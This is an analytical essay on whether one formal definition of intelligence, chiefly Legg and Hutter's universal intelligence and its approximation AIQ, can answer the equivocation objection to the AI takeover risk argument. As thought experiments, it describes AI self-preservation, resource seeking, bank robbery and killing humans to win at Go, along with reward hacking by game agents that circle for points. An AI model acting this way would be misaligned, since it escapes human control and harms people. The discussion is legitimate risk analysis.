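# Formal single measures of intelligence as an answer to the equivocation objection in AI risk arguments

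## The equivocation objection and what a single measure must do

The equivocation objection is a criticism of the best-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity. The argument is roughly that machines will become far more intelligent than people, that people will then be unable to control them, and that high intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. Critics reply that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between these claims, so the conclusion does not follow. An obvious answer is to use one formal definition of intelligence throughout. Several candidates exist, some with a good deal of mathematics behind them. Whether any of them can rescue the argument depends on the details of the argument and the objection.

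In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave a reason not to assume that such a machine would be docile.

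### The premises

Written out, the risk argument looks like this:

1. Machine intelligence will rise well past the human level, often through AI improving AI (the growth premise).
2. A system at that level would be beyond human control (the danger premise).
3. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).
4. So advanced AI threatens humanity.

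An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The hedge "more or less" allows for paradoxical cases, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

Müller and Cannon (2021) give the fullest statement of the objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They combine the growth and danger premises into a single "singularity claim", but it helps to keep the two apart, because a measure of intelligence might support one without the other. Strictly, the argument also needs the linking step that an uncontrolled system that could have almost any goal puts people at risk, which is easy to grant. The phrase "would be beyond human control" is stronger than necessary. The conclusion is only that there is a threat, so a serious chance of losing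 control would be enough.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses across the premises, makes an argument invalid even though each premise may look plausible. An example is "Strong drinks make people drunk; this coffee is a strong drink; so this coffee makes people drunk." "Strong" means high in alcohol in the first premise and concentrated in the second. Using one meaning throughout makes the argument valid, but then one premise is false. If "strong" means high in alcohol, the coffee isn't strong, and if it means concentrated, strong drinks don't always make people drunk, since strong tea doesn't. Müller and Cannon think the risk argument has the same problem.

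### Two senses of one word

Critics who raise the equivocation objection think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but they object that the premises need different readings.

In the claims about growth and danger, Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean what they call general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which suggests an agent like us with more of the abilities we have. In the orthogonality thesis, they take the word to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They find this notion in Bostrom's gloss on the thesis, in the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and in classical decision theory. In decision theory,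 a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theory takes these utilities as given. A more intelligent agent gets better at maximising them, but nothing in the formalism leads it to question them.

Müller and Cannon argue that the equivocation remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, while the machine in the danger premise has general intelligence as a whole.

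Suppose, then, that all the premises concern general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revision. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see it as a poor way to spend a life. A superintelligence that beats people in virtually every domain should presumably be able to do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could say that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would be able to but never inclined to, would reflect without revising them, or would revise them without acting on the revision. Müller and Cannon conclude that the thesis would need substantial new arguments, because humans do sometimes reflect, revise and act.

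Suppose instead that all the premises concern instrumental intelligence. Such superhuman systems already existed when Müller and Cannon wrote. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess and Go better than any human, but it endangered nobody because a chess program has no access to anything beyond its board. In the stories where such a program becomes dangerous, it starts to deal with things beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose only goal is to play better chess, and which therefore comes to seek electricity, computing power and its own survival. Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean the range of things an agent treats as relevant. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order within a fixed frame, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an instrumental intelligence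 that can widen its frame in this way has become a general intelligence, and they see no reason why the widening should stop just short of the machine's own goals.

Müller and Cannon use the example of "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and hugely improved Go program that wants only to win at Go. In the usual risk story, it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, that it cannot win while switched off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. For the story to work, it must also never think that some things matter more than Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon can find no principled way to separate the thoughts it can have from the thoughts it can't.

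They consider patching the argument with an extra assumption. One option is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover better goals by reflecting, and orthogonality would still hold. They object that the argument's defenders have neither stated nor justified such a strong relativism. Another is to assume that a machine could see what is right but have no motive to do it. They say this raises hard questions of its own, including whether a superintelligence without motivation would threaten anyone. They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough for the argument's claim of danger and instrumental enough for its claim of orthogonality, but add that capable instrumental AI could still do great damage through bad design or bad use.

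### Why an intelligent agent might keep its goals

The defence has roughly adopted the idea of insight without motive. Two months after the paper appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs. He takes up the four possibilities in turn. He argues that a superintelligence unable to reflect on its goals would not be a superintelligence, and that one that revised its goals and then ignored the revision makes no sense, because an AI's goals are just what it acts to achieve. How often such a machine would reflect is an open question, but the reply rests mainly on what happens when it does.

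A paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal would need a standard for comparing goals. Its goal at that moment would still be to maximise paperclips, so it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and would nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser unless it changed its goal, and offer 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complied. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

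In discussing the Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, but it will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and this is to its credit. Suppose the program takes "negative utility" to mean fewer Go wins. Then the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false, because the number of Go wins is among the things held equal. A very intelligent program will reject this statement for the same reason it rejects the one about the moon.

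This reply answers the charge of invalidity. Müller and Cannon said that no single notion of intelligence could be broad enough to make an AI dangerous and still allow it any goal. Instrumental intelligence with an unrestricted frame seems to be such a notion, because an agent can think about everything, including ethics, and weigh all of it by one fixed standard. But the reply does not show that actual machines will have a fixed standard. Häggström doubts that humans have final goals at all and attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want, and an AI could be confused too.

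Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reaches a similar position by a slightly different route. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that some problem-solving abilities can't be had, or can't be learned, without certain goals. Dung thinks AI practice gives some evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and engineers can train it to excel on more or less any reward function, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems learned to circle endlessly because circling earned points. Dung leaves open whether anyone could train the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence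 on just any reward, and whether the point applies to systems trained in other ways.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attempts the kind of refutation Dung asks for. It calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Pain and bitter tastes steer learning before any reasoning starts. This is persuasive about animals, but it shows only that learning needs some values to steer it. A reward function provides them in a machine, and the orthogonality thesis is about how widely those values can vary.

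Häggström concedes that a paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips for morality if three claims were all true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them must act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the argument from goal preservation assumes what it set out to prove, namely that stable final goals of that kind are possible. Parts of the package have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. Häggström doubts the whole package but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the package is true, human survival is not guaranteed, because the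 true morality might not favour us.

Dung goes further and argues that internalism would not help even if it were true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine will still have killed everyone.

### Cognitive ability and the power to achieve goals

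A separate objection places the equivocation between the argument's claims about growth and its claims about danger. It appears in an Effective Altruism (EA) Forum thread that richard_ngo (2019) started, *How much EA analysis of AI safety as a cause area exists?* A user called antimonyanthony, summarising an essay by the writer Magnus Vinding, warned of "a big equivocation fallacy" between the problem-solving that machines had shown in games and the ability to achieve goals in physical reality. Vinding called the summary fairly fair and distinguished two senses of "intelligence", the ability to achieve goals in general and advanced cognitive ability, which is roughly what IQ tests measure in humans. People treat the two as nearly the same, but Vinding thinks the difference is enormous.

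Cognitive ability, in this sense, is located in the brain, while the ability to achieve goals also depends on hands, vocal cords, upright walking, tools, culture and ultimately the whole economy. Vinding suggests that if everyone lost their hands, civilisation would probably end, however intelligent people were. Vinding (2017) had already written, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, that IQ covers only part of cognitive ability and that cognitive ability is only part of what lets people achieve their goals. A machine with cognition far above ours therefore need not be far better than us at achieving goals, especially since humans with computers already have superhuman cognition in many domains.

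Vinding takes the wide sense of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in general, from Legg and Hutter, and considers it wide enough to cover what an entire economy does. Müller and Cannon use the same definition for instrumental intelligence, but they treat it as the *narrow* sense, and find it too narrow, because it leaves out reflection on goals. A defender who uses this definition throughout can follow Häggström on orthogonality, but then faces Vinding's problem in full. To establish the growth premise, the defender must show that machines are getting better at achieving goals in the world, not just that they are getting cleverer. The gap between the two may be smaller than Vinding thinks, since a machine can use existing tools and institutions as people do, but someone has to argue for this.

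Another option is to say very little about what intelligence is, as the philosopher David Chalmers did in an influential 2010 analysis of the intelligence explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, remarks that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition by arguing that there is something like intelligence, that many cognitive capacities correlate with it, that these capacities might explode, and that intelligence therefore might too. Hutter mostly agrees, but complains that the argument leaves unclear what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like, or what an explosion of intelligence would mean to outside observers. A worry that matters more here is that the correlations come from familiar minds, and a machine might improve in the correlated capacities without any change in whatever makes a system hard to control.

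### What one definition has to do

Defining "intelligence" as the same quantity in every premise removes the equivocation and so easily resolves the objection to the argument's validity. The dispute then moves to whether the premises are true of that quantity. Müller and Cannon foresaw this, and said that at least one premise would be false on any single reading. Their claim has to be tested separately for each definition.

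Some objections to AI risk arguments dispute whether a claim is true rather than what its terms mean, and no choice of definition will settle these by itself. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related risk argument without objecting to the word "intelligence". It targets the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental ones, such as power. It argues that the leading defences do not establish this claim in a form strong enough for the risk argument.

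A measure is univocal if its author defines it once and it keeps that meaning in every premise. A univocal measure must meet five requirements to be useful to the risk argument.

1. It has one definition throughout. Otherwise the argument is invalid and nothing else about the measure matters.
2. It applies to actual systems. The growth premise is a forecast about machines that people build and about where humans stand relative to them. If nobody can even estimate the score of a real machine or a real person, no evidence can bear on the forecast.
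3. It makes the growth premise plausible. A quantity that machines will never have much more of than humans cannot carry them past us.
4. It makes the danger premise plausible. Plenty of quantities might soar without anyone losing control of anything; skill at chess did.
5. It makes the orthogonality thesis plausible. If a high score already guarantees decent goals, then high scorers are nothing to fear.

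The standard is "plausible" rather than "certain" because the conclusion concerns a risk. Each of the last three conditions is trivial to satisfy alone, but meeting all five at once is hard. If intelligence is defined as the power to escape human control, the danger premise becomes true by definition, and everything that was in doubt now depends on the growth premise. If it is defined as processing speed, growth is easy to support, but it is unclear why that growth would be dangerous. If the definition includes good judgement about ends, orthogonality fails.

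### Rankings and scales

A definition can be univocal and still give less than the premises need, because measures differ in how much structure they have.

A full ranking puts any two systems in order or ties them, like the finishing order of a race. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unordered. If one system is better at proving theorems and another is better at handling people, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. An interval scale gives the size of the gaps as well as the order. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, whereas the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

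Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, press this point against talk of an intelligence explosion. They note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering. But an ordering is not enough. Suppose a system's score over time is $I(t) = e^{kt}$, with $k$ positive. If only the order of scores is meaningful, the logarithm of the score is an equally good measure, and it rises along the straight line $kt$. Whether growth accelerates then depends on an arbitrary choice of measure. An interval scale prevents this because it allows changes only to the zero point and the unit, and an accelerating curve still accelerates after either change. Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a zero that is not arbitrary.

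Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that systems can even be fully ranked by intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to the instrumental definition, so their objection is not about equivocation. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them into one number. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as reasonable will give it a very different score.

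Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, treat this as one side of a wider split. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, measurable across all systems, and tend to see superintelligence as the main risk. Pluralists think different minds have capacities with no common scale, and worry about particular systems in particular settings. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked, a method that would work badly in a forest. A pluralist denies that the ant and a forest animal are solving one problem more or less well. A defender of the risk argument doesn't need to settle this dispute, and can instead stipulate a quantity and ask whether it will grow and whether its growth is dangerous. Realism becomes important when someone wants to infer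 everything else a system can do from a few test results.

The premises require different amounts of structure in a measure of intelligence. The orthogonality premise needs only levels of some kind, which a partial ranking supplies. The danger premise needs a threshold above which control fails. A full ranking would do for this, but less may be enough, since Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity through superiority in a few strategically important domains without being a superintelligence. The growth premise requires the most structure. A ranking is enough to say that AI will go past the human level, but saying that it will go "well past" that level requires some way of comparing distances, as does any claim that self-improving machines will improve at an increasing rate.

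## Universal intelligence: the definition and its uncomputability

Universal intelligence is the most general of the formal candidates. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes it as a definition for people, animals and machines. The paper starts from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in "a wide range of environments", which it distils from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. It then replaces each part of this definition with mathematics, which gives every possible agent a single number, Υ (upsilon). Υ easily meets the first of the five requirements, since it has one definition throughout. The second requirement, that the measure applies to actual systems, is harder to meet because no computer program can calculate Υ.

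### From a sentence to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are its observations, and its winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they were biased, an intelligent player would notice and change its guess.

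Formally, the agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment $\mu$ is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The definition uses no other information about the agent, so Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous look-up table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

Legg and Hutter use reward to represent an agent's goal because some agents don't understand language. People train dogs the same way, by rewarding the behaviour they want. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, to collect reward, but what earns it varies between environments, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

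An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Without some restriction, the total reward in an endless game could be infinite. The usual remedy shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per turn, but any such factor limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With a factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 turns. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

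For the "wide range of environments" they take every such environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

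In this formula, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs $p$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so it depends somewhat on the choice of reference machine.

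An environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves it. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, but then gives 58. Nobody marks 58 as correct, because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for preferring simpler hypotheses.

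The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the wide range of environments but reject this weighting. They find "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one. Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity precise once someone has chosen a reference machine. Their second objection is still a good one, but it concerns whether Υ is a good guide to success in the actual world. Υ could be a poor guide and still be well defined.

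Complexity is also different from difficulty. A very complex environment has little weight, but it may pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. Legg and Hutter chose complexity deliberately, since Occam's razor concerns how complicated a hypothesis about the world is, not how hard it is to do well in that world.

Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of an agent's success over the whole set $E$ of environments:

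$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

### A toy case

Suppose there were only three environments, and two agents with the following expected rewards.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | about 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.00098 × 0.1, or about 0.216. The specialist scores about 0.029. It is perfect at C, but C has only 1/256 of the weight of A, so this adds less than 0.001 to its score. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that can learn a little about almost anything.

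### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible Υ. Υ grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in and weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

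No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on $K$, which is uncomputable. Even with the weights supplied, working through every possible future would take too much computation to be practical. AIXI matters here because no future AI can have a higher Υ.

### Why no program can compute it

To find the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, one could try every program, starting with the shortest, and wait for one that prints the string. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A short program that has been running for a year might still print the string, or it might never do so.

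No cleverer method can compute $K$ either. Suppose a program could. With a few added lines, it could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. The whole program might be ten thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by the definition of $K$, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes $K$. The weights in Υ have the form $2^{-K}$, so Υ is uncomputable as well.

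But uncomputability comes in degrees, and $K$ has one of the milder kinds. One can run all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in every round. The length of the shortest program that has printed the string so far is an upper bound on $K$. This bound falls over time and eventually reaches the true value, although there is no general way to tell when. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call such quantities limit computable and compare the procedure to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. They argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful in guiding practical research.

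AIXI as Hutter first defined it fails this test. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and it is very hard to establish that they are tied. Leike and Hutter prove that this problem disappears for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, if one also changes a detail of how it values the future. So a program can at least approach an agent that is nearly at the top of the scale.

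### What one can still know about a score

An upper bound on an environment's complexity $K$ gives a lower bound on its weight in Υ. Because rewards are never negative, the reward an agent can expect in its first thousand turns is a lower bound on its expected total. Multiplying these two lower bounds for each environment, then adding the products over any list of distinct environments, gives a lower bound on the agent's Υ.

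Such bounds can sometimes show which of two agents scores higher. The reference machine reads its programs in a way that keeps the sum of all the weights to at most 1. Suppose the three environments in the toy case are only part of the full collection. They have about 0.282 of the weight, which leaves at most 0.718 for everything else. The generalist leads by 0.187, so to overtake it the specialist would have to score about 0.26 more on average across all the remaining weight. Once one agent's lead is greater than the remaining weight, the other cannot overtake it. This works even if 2, 5 and 10 are only upper bounds on the true complexities.

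It will rarely work for two capable agents. Both will do well in the simple environments, so any difference between them will lie in complex environments with tiny weights, and the uncertainty about everything else will be larger than that difference.

Legg and Hutter compare four very simple agents by reasoning about what each can learn. The first acts at random, so it exploits no regularities in its environment. The second keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. It will beat the random agent in almost any environment that has some regularity, but it can't learn to alternate between two actions because it doesn't remember its own last move. The third can, because it looks back two turns. On a playground slide where climbing earns nothing, resting at the bottom earns a little, and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as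 resting, none of these three will reliably climb, because none looks beyond the next reward. The fourth agent looks two rewards ahead, so it will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that each agent has a higher Υ than the one before.

The conclusion is convincing, but it depends on how the environments are weighted. No agent outperforms a different agent in every environment, because one can always write an environment that rewards exactly what the second agent does and the first does not. Legg and Hutter's ordering assumes that such perverse environments carry little weight. They also say that more complex agents are usually difficult to order by theory alone.

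### Can an uncomputable quantity appear in a premise?

The claim that machines will have far more Υ than people can be meaningful even if no procedure gives the Υ of a machine or a person, because a quantity can have a definite value without a general method for finding it. For example, any particular program either halts or runs forever, and people can prove which for many programs, although no single method works for all of them. Similarly, for a fixed reference machine, every agent has exactly one Υ, and one agent's score is either higher than another's or not.

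Legg and Hutter defend Υ, their definition of intelligence, by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Roughly, an infinite sequence is random if it has no regularity that would let anyone compress it. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians apply a large number of tests and call a sequence random if it passes them all. These tests correspond to benchmarks of intelligence, and a sequence that passes them may still have a pattern they missed. If randomness were defined as passing the tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed an obvious rule but passed every test, and the definition would count it as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

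This is a good reply, and Υ has one advantage over randomness. Success in an environment raises the lower bound on an agent's Υ, and no later result can reduce that bound, whereas a sequence that has passed any number of randomness tests might still show a pattern on the next.

The reply shows that the growth premise is meaningful when "intelligence" means Υ. Whether the premise is true depends only on how machines and people actually compare, even if nobody knows the answer, but a forecaster needs evidence for the comparison. Evidence is also needed to meet the five requirements, because they include premises being plausible and not just meaningful. Rough estimates would be enough if they covered today's machines, people, and enough past machines to show a trend.

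The estimate for people is the most troublesome. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments but don't know how they would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether a person's Υ might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms. If it isn't, the growth premise could already be true of ordinary programs that nobody has trouble controlling, which would cast doubt on the danger premise. So it isn't safe to assume that people are near the top of the existing range.

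### Replacing the uncomputable part

One way to get evidence is to replace $K$ with something a program can calculate. Legg and Hutter suggest $Kt$, a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A search for the program with the smallest $Kt$ always finishes, because it can ignore programs that have run for too long. It also seems reasonable not to call a short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

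The swap produces a computable quantity that differs from Υ. A defender of the risk argument could still avoid equivocation by using this quantity in every premise. But if the evidence for growth concerned the computable quantity and the case for danger concerned Υ, the argument would again use "intelligence" in two senses, and the defender would need a further argument that the two quantities rise together.

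*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) identifies a related problem in a theory of prediction that uses the same kind of weights. Critics of the theory object that its predictions depend on an arbitrary reference machine and can't be computed. Its defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulates, and that computable approximations exist. Neth shows that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. The defence of Υ is weaker still on this point, because an agent's Υ is a fixed sum, so accumulating data can't remove the effect of an arbitrary choice of machine. Anyone who adopts a computable version of Υ has to defend their choice of version.

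### AIQ, a practical approximation

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating $K$ by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, and using each program as an environment. Any particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability $2^{-10}$, which is the weight that a program of that length should have. Short programs therefore turn up more often by themselves, and the estimate is a plain average of the rewards that the agent collects in $N$ sampled programs:

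$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Several programs may produce the same environment, and all of them count towards its weight. This differs slightly from Υ, where only the shortest counts, but it saves a great deal of computation. In the C-test, an earlier test of machine intelligence, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

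Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps on a single turn, so they never had to wait for one that would run forever. Because there is no general way to tell whether a program will keep its total reward below 1, they dropped that condition, ran each trial for a fixed number of turns, and scaled rewards to lie between −100 and +100. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

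They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) is a more general form of the same method.
- HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ) but also adjusts its own learning rate.
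- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI.

In trials of 100,000 turns, Random scored zero, as intended. The other agents' scores rose in the order listed, with MC-AIXI highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. All the learning agents did worse in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. Letting MC-AIXI search more before each action raised its score consistently, but letting it build larger models of the world helped only up to a point. This is slight but direct evidence that more computing can raise an agent's score on a measure close to Υ, at least for very simple agents.

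Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, although Legg and Veness had found no real effect. Vadinský judged the test largely reliable, but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine, and perhaps not yet complex enough to separate agents clearly. In a review later that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still considered AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence.

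*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) appears to be the most recent application. It compares two deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, with classical Q-learning. All of them reached about the same maximum score given enough training, but their scores differed greatly when training was short, and the neural-network agents started from a lower level.

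Nobody seems to have published an AIQ score for a language model or a human. The closest work on language models is *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), which tested twelve of them on a new version of the C-test. The models had to continue sequences, and Hernández-Orallo estimated each sequence's difficulty with a version of $Kt$ that uses a small language model as its reference machine. Success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 over 51 sequences. Levin's measure can therefore support a working test of current AI, as Legg and Hutter had hoped. But the test does not estimate Υ, because it grades problems by how hard the solution is to find. Its sequences also don't respond to the agent, so the agent never has to explore, which was Legg and Veness's criticism of the original C-test.

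Scoring a human is difficult mostly because the test would take too long. Testing an agent on 10,000 programs for 100,000 turns each takes a billion turns, which would take a person nearly 32 years at one move per second without sleep. Shorter trials on fewer programs would be feasible but less precise. More time wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that a person can't be reset. Legg and Hutter noted that a test with a set order of environments has to reset the agent between them so that it can't learn the order and cheat. A tester can restore a software agent to its original state, but a person will remember the earlier environments.

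## Universal intelligence and real-world ability: the weighting of environments

Even an exact value of Υ could be a poor guide to what a system can do in our world, because Υ depends on how much weight each environment gets. That weight halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program, and the length of that program depends on which reference machine is chosen. Choosing a different machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. On any simple machine, most of the weight goes to tiny environments that are nothing like ours.

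### Why a change of machine can reverse a ranking

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine only up to a limit. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first receives a translator, much as one computer can emulate another. If the translator is $c$ bits long, no shortest program grows by more than $c$ bits in the move. The same is true in the other direction, so for any two machines $U$ and $U'$ some constant $c$ satisfies

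$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter point out that $c$ is the same for every $x$, and they expect it to be small for reasonable machines. If a string has a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 100 bits hardly matters.

It matters a great deal for Υ because complexity is in the exponent. A shift of $c$ bits can multiply or divide a weight by $2^c$, and the heaviest environments have the shortest programs, for which a few bits are a large change. In the toy case of the generalist and the specialist, suppose that a second machine gives environments A, B and C complexities of 8, 9 and 1 instead of 2, 5 and 10, so that no complexity changes by more than 9 bits.

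| Environment | New $K$ | New weight | Added to generalist's score | Added to specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 |
| B | 9 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | about 0.054 | about 0.501 |

The specialist trailed by 0.029 to 0.216 on the first machine. Now it leads by a factor of nine, although neither agent has changed.

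The theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order if one scores more than $2^{2c}$ times as much as the other, since no agent's Υ can change by more than a factor of $2^c$. With $c$ at 9, this requires a lead of about 262,000 to 1. Such leads are hard to achieve because some very simple environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. If one of these environments has a weight of 1/1000, every agent scores at least 0.001, and none can score more than 1000 times as much as another.

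In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved that the choice of machine can let one environment almost entirely determine an agent's score. If that environment is chess, an ordinary universal machine can be modified so that the one-bit program "1" produces chess and every other program is an ordinary program with eleven zeros in front. The new machine is still universal, since it can run everything the old one could. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2048. An agent's Υ is then half its expected reward at chess, to within 0.0005.

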